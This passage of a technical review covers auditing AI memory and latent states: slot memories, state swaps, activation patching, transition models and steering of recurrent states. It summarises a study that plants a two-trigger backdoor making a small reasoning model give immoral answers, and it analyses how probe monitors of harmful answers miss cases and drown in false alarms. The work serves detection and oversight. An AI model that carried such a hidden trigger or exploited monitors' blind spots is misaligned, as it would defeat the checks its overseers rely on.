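The second PNS-Bind experiment gave each fact its own slot. The fact's identity, such as a particular person's location, determines the slot's address exactly. The model learns what to write in the slot, and writing to one slot leaves the others unchanged. This removes the interference that overlapping keys cause in a memory matrix.

The researchers held back a set of test questions until they had finalised their code and pass marks. All three trained copies of the model correctly answered every question in this set about an attribute's latest value, while a model without memory got 26 per cent right. Accuracy was still above 99 per cent when more than 128 events separated a fact from the question.

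The interventions now had clear effects. Overall accuracy was about 0.75. Swapping the contents of the slots lowered it by about 0.14, and zeroing them lowered it by about 0.59, to chance. In a matched control with the same number of parameters and slots but no protected writes, swapping lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.03. The models' dependence on their memory therefore came from the protected writes rather than from extra capacity.

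Swapping the memory reduced accuracy much less than zeroing it did. Facts from the wrong history should be no more useful than none, so a swapped memory that stayed in place should also have reduced accuracy to about chance. The most likely explanation is that the model kept reading events after the swap and overwrote much of the foreign content. If so, the drop of 0.14 partly reflects how quickly the model overwrites its memory, and it understates how much the answers depend on that memory.

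The design failed its other main test, on questions that require two lookups, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's location. The three copies scored between 0.26 and 0.295, below the pass mark of 0.326. The model without memory scored 0.276. Only the first lookup uses exact addresses, and the model has to learn how to do the second. The researchers reported the result as a failure and withdrew any claim to general reasoning from memory.

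These models have about 25 million parameters, and the researchers tested them on a single synthetic benchmark after about two GPU-hours of training each. The release is self-published, with public code, models and raw results. The companion dataset card, *pns-world* (2026), links to a record of eleven deviations, four of which bear on a claim. The learned states failed in the first experiment, but they might not fail in larger models with more training.

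### A learned state that recall depends on

Chae (2026), in *Beyond Episodic AI*, tested a learned state without protected slots and got a very different result. His Cognitive Field Network, a transformer with about 77 million parameters, works in cycles. It keeps the final vector for every token processed in one cycle, and each layer can use these vectors in the next cycle.

In the main test, the network reads up to 16 randomly generated pairs of a name and an attribute. The text then disappears, and in the next cycle the network has to supply the attribute for one of the names. With the right state, it answered 97.6 to 100 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the number of pairs. With a state from an unrelated episode, it answered 1.3 to 2.8 per cent correctly, and with the connection to the previous cycle switched off, 1.7 to 3.5 per cent.

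The question was the same in all three conditions, so the correct answers must have come from the state. The wrong state was no better than no state, so the correct answers depended on the particular facts in the state, not just on some activity in it.

Chae also trained the network to remember a pair while it processed unrelated text for up to eight cycles. Recall was still perfect after ten cycles, then declined to about 95 per cent after 16, 45 per cent after 24 and 18 per cent after 32. With the wrong state, recall stayed at a few per cent throughout. An auditor could use swaps like these to measure how long a memory continues to affect behaviour, which a readout can't show.

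Two differences may explain why these states mattered when the first PNS-Bind states didn't. Chae trained his network on a task that it could solve only through the state, and gave it a separate vector for every token. The PNS-Bind models had exact stores they could use for some questions, and a smaller learned state that they had to keep updating. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. Chae's evidence comes from one small model with synthetic facts. An assistant that can find an allergy in its notes or in the current conversation might depend far less on its state.

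### Choosing the donor

Swapping activations can disrupt a model as well as give it different information. Choosing donor inputs carefully helps to separate these effects. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model that processes 32 latent tokens before classifying a request as safe or unsafe. They replaced the activations at those 32 positions with activations from another request of similar length that the model had classified correctly.

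The model's confidence in the correct answer generally fell when the other request had the opposite label, and rose on average when the labels matched. Disruption alone would probably have lowered confidence in both cases, so the latent activations must contain information about safety that the model uses.

This model can also write out its latent reasoning on demand, including a case that the request is safe and a case that it is unsafe. The swap doesn't test whether these texts are accurate. The component that writes them was trained to reproduce another model's reasoning, and the model doesn't use the texts to make its decision. Islam and colleagues also replaced all the latent positions together, so the result doesn't show whether the model weighs one case against the other.

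### Activation patching

Activation patching works like a state swap but can be as narrow as one layer at one position. Aswal and colleagues used three runs:

1. The clean run processes the original question.
2. The corrupted run processes a different question that has a different answer.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but with one or more activations copied in from the clean run.

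If the copied activations are enough to produce the original answer, the patched run's output should resemble the clean run's. To measure this, Aswal and colleagues compare the probabilities that the runs give to each possible next token. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean probabilities P and another set Q is

KL = Σ P ln(P / Q)

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. After averaging over the tokens of the answer, the recovery score is

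IE = 1 - KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

IE stands for indirect effect. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, and 0 means it didn't help.

Suppose the assistant's next word can only be "pasta" or "satay". With the allergic user's state, the clean run gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The corrupted run uses a state without the allergy and gives 0.2 and 0.8. Patching one layer's memory from the clean run changes this to 0.7 and 0.3. Then

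KL(corrupted) = 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.146

KL(patched) = 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.3) = 0.116

IE = 1 - 0.116 / 1.146 = 0.90

The patch raised the probability of "pasta" from 0.2 to 0.7, closing 71 per cent of the gap to the target of 0.9, but the IE score is 0.90. IE therefore shouldn't be read as the share of behaviour restored. The score can also be negative. A patch that lowered the probability of "pasta" to 0.1 would score -0.53.

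A high score means the copied activations can restore the original behaviour even though the rest of the run would lead to a different output. A score near zero means they can't do so alone, though they might still contribute in combination with other parts of the clean run.

On graph tasks, patching the thoughts restored nothing in any of the GPT-2 models, while patching the question's positions restored a great deal. On arithmetic, patching single thoughts had small effects, but patching all of them together gave the best recovery in Coconut, the altered Coconut and CODI. An auditor who tested the thoughts one at a time would therefore have underestimated their combined effect.

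The Llama version of Coconut shows how patching and ablation can lead to different conclusions. Removing its thoughts lowered its arithmetic accuracy by 21 percentage points, but patching them all into a corrupted run had a negligible effect. Perhaps the model needs something at those positions before it can answer, but gets the details of the problem from elsewhere.

### A few influential directions

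Aswal and colleagues also tested which parts of a thought matter. For each thought, they calculated how much a small change to each number in the vector would change the model's error. They then found the few directions that accounted for 95 per cent of this sensitivity across many problems, and either removed the part of the thought along those directions or multiplied it by up to 100. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

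On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions made every model worse, while removing random ones had almost no effect. This suggests that the models mostly use a small part of each thought. An auditor can check whether a probe reads from that part. If it reads only from the rest, it may be decoding something the model ignores. The method doesn't show what information the sensitive directions carry.

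On graphs, removing these directions left accuracy unchanged, but strongly amplifying them changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did, in both Coconut and the pause model. Aswal and colleagues take this to mean that influence is a matter of degree, and that even a dispensable thought has some influence. The arithmetic results support the first point well. The amplification result is weaker evidence for the second, because multiplying a vector by 50 makes it very different from those the model normally produces. Showing that later layers respond to such an extreme value doesn't establish that they responded to the ordinary one.

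### Backup circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a computation. Aswal and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often have several circuits for the same behaviour, and that when researchers disable one, others may take over.

Suppose a hybrid assistant holds the peanut allergy in both its recurrent state and its attention cache, and avoids peanuts if either contains it. Zeroing the allergy in only one of them changes nothing, because the other still has it. An auditor who tried each in turn might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would make the assistant suggest satay again. With ten possible copies, there are 1,023 combinations to remove, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

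Patching can reveal what the ablations miss. If the auditor copies the allergic user's recurrent state into a run for someone without allergies, the assistant starts avoiding peanuts, even though removing that state from the allergic user's run has no effect. This works only if either copy of the allergy information is sufficient. If the assistant needed both copies to agree, removing one would change its behavior and inserting one would not.

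Aswal and colleagues argue that when a model still gets the right answer without its thoughts, they may be redundant, so this doesn't show that the model wasn't using them when they were present. The argument is sound, and the altered Coconut is a clear example, since its thoughts affected its arithmetic even though it did better without them.

For Coconut on graphs, there is much less evidence that the thoughts were one of two sufficient routes to the answer. If they had been, patching them into a corrupted run should have restored some of the original behaviour, and it restored none. The corrupted question may have overridden the effect of the patched thoughts. But apart from the extreme amplification, nothing in these experiments shows that the thoughts influenced Coconut's answers on graphs.

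The distinction matters most when an auditor is investigating a particular event. If the assistant suggested satay on 4 June, rerunning that evening without the recurrent state shows what the assistant would have done without it, including any compensation by other circuits. To find out what the state contributed that evening, the auditor needs to prevent this compensation. With a full recording of the run, they can do this by changing the state while holding the suspected backup circuits at their recorded values. Any change in the output must then have come through the remaining routes. This shows the state's part in that one run, but not how the assistant would behave if a developer deleted the state.

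## Describing the transitions and predicting behaviour from them

A replay of 4 June can show what the assistant's state contributed to the satay suggestion. To predict what the assistant will suggest in July, an auditor needs to know how its states change. The update rule fully specifies these changes, but applying it means running the assistant. A transition model is a simpler substitute that sorts the states into a few groups and gives the probability of moving from each group to every other.

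If we know a system's complete state, knowing its earlier history does not improve the forecast. This is called the Markov property. It may not hold when we group states together, because two states in the same group can lead to different groups.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Researchers often test these ideas on artificial data from a hidden Markov model, a process whose state is hidden from observers. The state changes at random with fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol at each step.

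Suppose a user's messages are about either cooking or travel, and the topic stays the same from one message to the next with probability 0.9. A message mentions food with probability 0.8 if the topic is cooking and 0.2 if it is travel. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the topic is cooking, then sees a message that mentions food. Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

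The topic may change before the next message, so the belief about that message is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This number contains all the information in the history that helps predict later messages, so a network that predicts them well probably encodes something equivalent to it.

The belief can take many values, even though the topic has only two. If the second message also mentions food, the belief about the third rises to 0.84. An auditor who sorted beliefs into "probably cooking" and "probably travel" would put 0.74 and 0.84 in the same group. But if the next message doesn't mention food, a belief of 0.74 falls to 0.43, while a belief of 0.84 falls only to 0.55. The two runs end up in different groups, even though they started in the same group and received the same input. Knowing how long each run had already spent in "probably cooking" would have helped the auditor tell them apart.

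### Automata, fixed points and belief geometry

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) cites work from 1989 onwards that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton is a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, the table has two states, and the state switches after each one and stays the same after each zero. Anyone with a correct table can predict the network's answer to a sequence of any length. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted such tables in 2018 by querying the network and looking for counterexamples.

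Other researchers looked for fixed points, states that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays the same. In the cooking example, if no new evidence arrives, each step turns a belief b into 0.1 + 0.8b. The fixed point is 0.5, and each step shrinks the distance to it by a fifth. If every message mentions food, the belief settles at about 0.87. In a trained network, the derivative of the update rule at a fixed point shows whether nearby states move towards it or away from it. Fixed points are less useful for a language model because its input changes at every token. An ordinary transformer's cache also grows at every token, so it never returns to an earlier state.

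Later work studied continuous beliefs rather than discrete tables. X credits Shai and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a transformer's residual stream can represent the geometry of beliefs like the one in the example, with similar beliefs at nearby points. In 2025 Torre and colleagues analysed recurrent networks that imitate hidden Markov models and found that continuous dynamics produced the apparently discrete transitions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a network contains discrete states just because the process it learned from has them.

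### Building a transition model

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests when such a grouping is justified. An exploratory version appeared in May 2026, and the current one replaces its design and main results. X trained small two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six visible symbols. X kept the transition probabilities between hidden states fixed but varied how much the symbols revealed about the states. One of the states produced its most common symbol 78 per cent of the time in the easy condition but only 24 per cent in the hard condition, where the other symbols were almost as common.

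There were 15 models, five for each condition. All of them came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an improvement of 0.1 nats means giving about 10 per cent more probability, on average, to what actually happens.) The analysis then had four steps:

1. A clustering algorithm sorted activations from one point in the residual stream into four groups, and X matched each group to a hidden state using known labels.
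2. On new sequences, X counted how often each group followed each other group. If group A occurred 1,000 times and group B came next 200 times, the estimated probability of moving from A to B is 0.2.
3. X tested how much history mattered by predicting the next group from no history, from the current group, and from the last two groups.
4. X replaced an activation with the average for one group and compared the model's output with the symbols that the corresponding hidden state produces.

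The table shows the divergence between the estimated and true transition probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows how much the current group helped predict the next one.

| Condition | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled groups | Gain from knowing the current group (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.032 |
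| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.0004 |

In the easy condition, the estimated transitions were much closer to the truth than those from shuffled groups, but estimates from an untrained transformer were almost as close. An untrained transformer's activations still reflect the symbols it has just read, and in this condition those symbols reveal a lot about the hidden state. The transition model's fair accuracy here is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything. Training clearly helped only in the medium condition.

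Adding the previous group improved predictions by a further 0.011 nats in the easy condition and 0.005 in the medium one, so the current group carries most of the information that the last two groups provide. However, the published probabilities imply that knowing the true hidden state would improve predictions of the next hidden state by about 0.32 nats, three times the gain from knowing the group in the easy condition. The groups only approximate the hidden states, partly because the visible symbols don't fully reveal those states. In the easy condition, even the best possible observer identifies the hidden state only 56 per cent of the time, and the groups match it 49 per cent of the time.

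In the hard condition the grouping failed, although the models predicted almost as well as possible. X suggests that their activations vary smoothly and don't form four reusable regions. An auditor who finds no transition model for an assistant's memory therefore can't conclude that the memory is empty or unused.

### Forcing a state

The fourth step tests whether the groups affect the model's output. In the cooking example, the model should give a mention of food a probability of 0.8 when the state is forced to "cooking" and 0.2 when it is forced to "travel". The next table shows how far the transformers' outputs were from the predictions for the forced states.

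| Condition | No change | Correct group forced | Wrong group forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium conditions, only forcing the correct group moved the output towards the prediction. In the hard condition, forcing the wrong group worked just as well. The divergences there are small because all four hidden states produce similar symbols.

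Even the correct group left a sizeable error in the easy condition. One likely reason is that the prediction assumes certainty about the hidden state, while each group averages over activations from uncertain moments. If the "probably cooking" group contained only the beliefs 0.74 and 0.84, its average would be 0.79, and the model should assign a probability of 0.67 to a mention of food, rather than 0.8.

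X also swapped in activations from other sequences, which avoids giving the model an artificial average. In the easy condition, an activation from a different group changed the output 27 times as much as one from the same group (0.236 compared with 0.009). The difference between the two effects fell from 0.227 in the easy condition to 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one.

The same experiments raise a problem for research on belief geometry. A linear probe could recover the exact beliefs from the trained transformer's activations quite accurately, but it did about as well on the untrained transformer. A probe that received only the last four symbols was at least as accurate as either. So being able to read beliefs from activations doesn't show that training created them. Sparse autoencoders didn't improve the estimated transitions, and made them worse in the medium and hard conditions.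 With a second set of transition probabilities, the estimates again got worse as the symbols became less informative, and in the hard condition they were worse than those from random groups.

Applying the method to the peanut memory would be much harder. X started with a known number of hidden states, four, and labels for matching them to groups. An auditor could get neither for a memory built up over months of conversation. X does not claim that large language models work as state machines.

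### Forecasting harmful answers

An auditor may be able to forecast whether a model's final answer will be harmful without a full transition model. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, applied a probe to seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as they reasoned in writing. After every token, the probe estimated the probability that the final answer would be harmful. It combined hidden states from a dozen or more layers and kept the strongest value so far of each feature it had learned, so a brief warning sign could still affect later estimates.

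The resulting curve is called a probe trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues described each curve with 55 measurements, such as its final value, its slope and its largest fall from a peak, and trained a classifier on these measurements. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models, on test examples from the same collection as the training data.

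| Method | Labels used for training | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three language models, reading the written reasoning | None | 82.2 |
| Probe on the last token | The model's own behaviour | 85.5 |
| Probe on the whole run | Existing labelled conversations | 91.8 |
| Probe on the whole run | The model's own behaviour | 96.0 |
| Classifier of the probe trajectory | Existing conversations for the probe, the model's own behaviour for the classifier | 96.4 |

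Chrabąszcz and colleagues mainly compare the trajectory classifier with the probe that scored 91.8 per cent. But the classifier also learned from labels based on the model's own behaviour, and a probe trained on those labels scored 96.0 per cent without using the shape of the curve. On familiar data, a single score for the whole run therefore did about as well as the trajectory. A reading from a single token did worse, because such readings vary widely. Most of the benefit seems to come from collecting evidence over the run, and little from the order in which it appeared.

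The comparison with text is less informative because the language models saw only the reasoning and had no training examples. The probes were trained on labelled examples and could also use hidden states from the user's request. A fair text baseline would use both the request and the reasoning, and learn from the same labels.

The trajectory was more useful on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tested the methods on a second collection of conversations, the trajectory classifier beat the original probe for six of the seven models. For one Gemma model, the score rose from 30.7 to 80.2 per cent. (A score as low as 30.7 means the probe mostly ranked harmful cases below harmless ones, so it contained information but in reverse.)

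Cases where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful matter most to an auditor, because anyone reading only the reasoning would miss them. The single score and the trajectory each caught only about 40 per cent of these cases, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The trajectory did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Summarising each sentence with four numbers

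*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the hidden states of each sentence to four numbers: how spread out the sentence's token vectors are, how far their average has moved since the previous sentence, whether it is still moving in the same direction, and how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are. A 582-parameter controller uses these numbers to choose which earlier sentences remain available to the model and when the model stops reasoning.

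On Llama-3.1-8B, the method achieved or tied the best result on 13 of 16 datasets. To test whether the numbers mattered, Gong and colleagues shuffled them among the earlier sentences without moving the sentences. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 79.0 to 62.4 per cent. The four numbers therefore contain information about which sentences will be useful, even though they leave out almost everything in the hidden states.

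Gong and colleagues also built a version that replaces the hidden states with text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the written sentences. Its average accuracy across the four areas they tested was about 18 per cent lower than the original's in relative terms, but the difference varied greatly by task. It scored 30.5 per cent on one set of logic problems, where the original scored 64.8, but did about as well as the original on the school maths problems, with 82.8 per cent against 81.8.

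This evidence is about guiding a model's reasoning, which is easier to justify than forecasting what the model will do. The paper's forecaster judges whether a finished answer is correct, but it takes text embeddings as input, not hidden states. Its average agreement with the reference answers is between 76.7 and 79.3 per cent for three commercial models, although the abstract gives 84.1 per cent. Ordinary text judges did better on general knowledge and on logic and coding. The forecaster's biggest lead was on long documents, where it scored 99 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and the other judges scored between 5 and 9 per cent. These low scores suggest that the other judges approved nearly every answer while the reference marked nearly every answer wrong. If so, a forecaster that always predicted "wrong" would have scored above 90 per cent.

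### Detecting planted reasoning

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, looked for immoral reasoning in a model that reasons in latent thoughts. He trained a 124-million-parameter version of Coconut on 10,000 short stories about moral choices and planted a hidden behaviour in it. To "arm" the model, he trained it on immoral reasoning whenever the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model gives the immoral answer only when the prompt also contains a second trigger.

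The planted behaviour worked as intended. The model gave moral answers 94.2 per cent of the time with no trigger, 91.7 per cent with the arming trigger alone and 93.8 per cent with the release trigger alone. With both triggers, it gave immoral answers 87.6 per cent of the time.

Ramjee then trained linear probes to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He tested them on a different pair, prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with none. A single snapshot worked very well if taken early. A probe on the first latent thought was right 89.4 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell with each later thought and reached 58.3 per cent at the sixth, where guessing would give 50. An auditor who saw only the answers and treated every immoral one as a sign of arming would be right about 51 per cent of the time.

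In Ramjee's interpretation, the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it. However, the two sides of each pair differ in the arming trigger, so a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of that word. A trace that faded as the model continued would produce the same decline. To separate these explanations, Ramjee could add another meaningless word to some prompts and train the model to ignore it. If a probe detected this word just as well in the first thought, high accuracy would not be evidence of immoral reasoning.

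He also didn't change the latent thoughts to see whether the answers changed. They might not have changed, because *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's latent thoughts had little effect, and Aswal and colleagues found that the importance of latent thoughts depended on the task. Ramjee's probe is useful because it predicts whether adding the release trigger would make the model misbehave. But simply searching the prompt for the arming trigger would predict this as well, if the auditor knew what to search for.

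### Why a good description can still forecast badly

An assistant's next output depends on the next input as well as on its state. An assistant that has stored the peanut allergy might leave satay out of its recipes, then recommend it when the user says she is cooking for a friend. Testing every combination of 1,000 possible messages at each of three turns would require a billion conversations, so in practice auditors have to assume something about what users will say when they forecast behaviour.

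Transition models also depend on the inputs. One hidden process generated all the sequences in X's experiments, but an assistant's inputs come from people. If an auditor finds that the assistant's state moves from "planning dinner" to "booking a table" 20 per cent of the time in March, that figure partly reflects users' habits that month. It could change during the holidays even if the assistant did not.

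In the cooking example without new evidence, each step shrinks a difference between states by a fifth, so less than 2 per cent of it remains after 20 steps. Small differences can also grow. If each step enlarged a difference by a tenth, a difference of one millionth would reach about 1 after 145 steps. In a language model, a difference as small as a rounding error can sometimes change all the text that follows. Short forecasts that the auditor renews at each step are therefore more reliable than long ones.

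A simplified model may also fail on data unlike those used to build it. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried to predict wrong answers in mathematics, a trajectory classifier trained on competition problems scored 18.7 points of AUROC lower on school word problems than one trained on the school problems themselves. The loss was only 3.3 points when a classifier trained on school problems was applied to competition problems. Both tasks involve mathematics, so an auditor couldn't easily have guessed which transfer would work. An assistant whose weights change during use could gradually move away from the data used to build its monitor, even if the task stayed the same.

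### Rare events

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose an assistant writes to its memory a million times and 10 of those writes are harmful. The monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful writes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

Only about 1 alert in 1,000 is for a harmful write. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to find nine or ten harmful writes.

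Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than raising the detection rate, since even perfect detection would add only half a real alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless write in 100,000. Showing that a monitor was that good, with 95 per cent confidence, would take at least 300,000 harmless writes without a false alarm. None of the AUROC figures above can establish this, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a monitor for rare events has to work at a very strict one.

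At the threshold Chrabąszcz and colleagues used for safe-looking reasoning, the monitor would catch about 4 of the 10 harmful writes and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

The developer could send each alert to a second monitor. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 9 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so 1 in 12 would be real. Two probes on the same activations are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but harmless recipe might confuse both. A better second check would restore the state from before the flagged write, replay the next few exchanges without that write, and see whether the assistant behaves differently. Running 10,000 such replays would be expensive but wouldn't take up a reviewer's time.

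## Changing a state to change behaviour

After a reviewer confirms that a write to the assistant's memory was harmful, the developer still has to repair the assistant. Reading the harmful content helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer can change it.

### Controllability and observability

Control engineers treat reading a system's state and changing it as separate problems. They call a system observable if they can work out its state from its outputs over time, and controllable if they can drive it from any state to any other by choosing its inputs.

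Take a system whose state is two numbers, p and q, with an input u and an output y:

p_t = 0.5 p_(t-1) + u_t

q_t = 0.9 q_(t-1)

y_t = p_t + q_t

Suppose an observer sees an output of 12 and then, with no input, an output of 10. Then p + q = 12 and 0.5p + 0.9q = 10, so the system started at p = 2 and q = 10. Two outputs are enough to recover the whole state. But the input never reaches q, so no choice of input can change its fall from 10 to 9 to 8.1.

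A linear system follows the rule s_t = A s_(t-1) + B u_t, with output y_t = C s_t. If its state has two numbers, it is observable when C and CA lie on different lines through the origin, and controllable when B and AB do. Here C = (1, 1) and CA = (0.5, 0.9) lie on different lines, so the system is observable. It is not controllable, because B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.5, 0) lie on the same line, and the inputs can change only p.

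The input can still hide q's effect on the output for a while. From the state (2, 10), an input of -10 changes p to -9 and q falls to 9, so the output is 0. If the input then stops, the next output is -4.5 + 8.1 = 3.6. Something similar could happen if a user tells the assistant to ignore a stored allergy. The assistant's suggestions would change, but the allergy would still be in its memory and could affect them again later.

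A developer who runs the model can easily copy every number in its state, whereas an engineer may have only one sensor on a boiler. The developer can also overwrite q directly instead of acting through u. But the developer can know that q is 10 without knowing whether q has to do with peanuts, the user's native language or nothing of interest. The hard part is knowing which numbers to change, by how much, and what else depends on them. The linear test doesn't help with this, and it doesn't apply directly to language models, which are nonlinear.

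### Three rules for steering

Steering means editing activations or states during a run to change what the model does. Wang and Reid compared three rules for replacing one concept, the source, with another, the target. Each rule uses two directions from the Jacobian lens, a for the source and b for the target, both scaled to length 1.

Projection transfer measures how much of the source the state x contains, removes that amount and adds the same amount of the target:

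x + (a · x)(b - a)

Sign-guarded steering, which Wang and Reid propose, ignores the sign of the measurement:

x + |a · x|(b - a)

Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of source and target. The table applies the rules to two states, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The lead is the target's coordinate minus the source's.

| Rule | From (2, 1) | Lead | From (-2, 1) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 1) | -1 | (-2, 1) | 3 |
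| Projection transfer | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, -1) | -1 |
| Sign-guarded steering | (0, 3) | 3 | (-4, 3) | 7 |
| Coordinate exchange | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, -2) | -3 |

All three rules move the state towards the target from (2, 1), but only the sign-guarded rule does so from (-2, 1). There, projection transfer moves -2, which subtracts 2 from the target, and exchange gives the target the source's -2. The sign-guarded edit raises the target's lead over the source by 2|a · x|(1 - a · b), which is never negative, though later layers might still lower the target's probability.

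Applying the guard repeatedly can make the changes larger. Applying it again to (-4, 3) gives (-8, 7) and then (-16, 15), whereas projection transfer leaves (0, -1) unchanged. Wang and Reid edited the middle half of the layers at every token of the prompt, and the recurrent state carried each edit forward. They therefore warn that sign-guarded edits can build up into larger changes, and that their results don't show which rule has the most effect for a given amount of change.

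### Changing the next word

Wang and Reid's first test prompts the model for an example of something, such as a country. Without the edit, the model would answer "Canada". The edit is meant to replace this with a target that the model ranks outside its top ten, such as "Brazil", and it succeeds if the target enters the model's top five predictions for the next token. The table shows the number of successes when they edited only the recurrent state. The last column shows the best of three controls, which used random directions and edits of the same size as the sign-guarded ones.

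| Model | Trials | Projection transfer | Exchange | Sign-guarded | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 32 | 31 | 290 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 0 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 115 | 7 | 662 | 10 |
| Nemotron hybrid | 621 | 7 | 0 | 489 | 17 |

With the best rule, changing only the recurrent state changed what these models output in 65 to 91 per cent of trials. The random controls show that disturbance alone doesn't explain this effect. On Mamba-2, reversing the direction of the edits produced no successes and lowered the target's rank in all 335 trials. When Wang and Reid limited each edit to a relative size of about 0.026 per cent, the target reached the top five in 49 trials but rose in rank in 332.

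A failed edit to a language model's state does not show that other edits would fail, whereas in a linear system the test on B and AB can prove that a direction is unreachable. A researcher who had tried only the first two rules on Mamba-2 would have seen at most one success in 335 trials, and might have wrongly concluded that nobody can steer the model through its state.

Editing the residual stream as well as the state raised the sign-guarded rule's successes to 333 of 335 on Mamba-2 and 621 of 621 on Nemotron. But edits that work separately don't always work together. In one trial on Mamba-1, "Brazil" initially ranked 20th among the model's predictions. Editing only the residual stream moved it to first, and editing only the state moved it to second. Editing both moved it to 11,560th, and the model's top prediction was the fragment "b".

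### Changing an answer that depends on the concept

To repair a memory, a developer needs the model to act on the new content as well as name it. Wang and Reid tested this with 90 two-step questions. One requires the model to identify Einstein and then give his first name. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the answer should change from "Albert" to "Isaac". With sign-guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream, all four recurrent models answered "Newton" instead.

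Each cell below gives two counts out of 90: how often the model gave the requested answer, and how often it output the edited concept itself.

| Model | Sign-guarded, state only | Sign-guarded, state and residual stream | Projection transfer, state and residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 55 | 11 / 12 |
| Mamba-2 | 2 / 10 | 6 / 37 | 1 / 3 |
| Mamba-3 | 16 / 14 | 0 / 74 | 14 / 21 |
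| Nemotron hybrid | 5 / 31 | 1 / 73 | 31 / 5 |

On Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer 16 times (15 excluding a question where the unedited model already gave it). Adding the residual edit undid all of these successes, and in 11 of them the model output the edited concept instead. For example, an edit from "elephant" to "snake" should have changed one answer to "tongue". The state edit alone did this, but with both edits the model answered "snake". Applying projection transfer to both the state and the residual still gave the requested answer 14 times, so the interference depends on the editing rule as well as the location of the edit.

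The Nemotron results suggest that a steering method should not be chosen by how well it changes the next word. The sign-guarded rule succeeded in every trial of the first test but led to the requested answer only once in this one. Projection transfer led to it 31 times, including on 29 of the 49 questions that Nemotron answers correctly without any edit. The Mamba models answer only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so some of their failures are probably due to the models' limited ability rather than to the edits.

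Wang and Reid don't establish why the models so often output the concept itself. I think the lens is probably part of the explanation, because it finds the direction that makes a model more likely to output a given word. If a developer pushed the peanut memory from "peanut" towards "almond", the assistant might suggest almond cake.

Removing what the lens finds can also have no effect. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from Mamba-2's recurrent state at each edited layer and token, and the model still answered all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. Removing just one of the residual stream's 2,560 numbers made it fail all 37. That number accounts for about 85 per cent of the stream's squared length on average, so the model probably needs it for almost everything. A large effect on behaviour therefore doesn't show that a developer has found a particular memory.

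### Amplifying part of a Mamba layer

A much blunter edit is to make part of a state larger. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for places where Mamba forces too much information through too few parameters. In Mamba-130M, they chose layer 20 (of 24, numbered from 0) because a measure of how widely a layer spreads its processing spiked there.

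They divided the layer's activations into 768 parts, kept the 668 that varied most with the input, and removed these one at a time. Removing any one of 435 parts lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction by more than 2 per cent, and they multiplied these parts by 5 during use. They multiplied another 155 parts, which had made little difference, by 2. The edit therefore amplifies 590 of the 768 parts, or 77 per cent of the layer, which is a large share to call a bottleneck.

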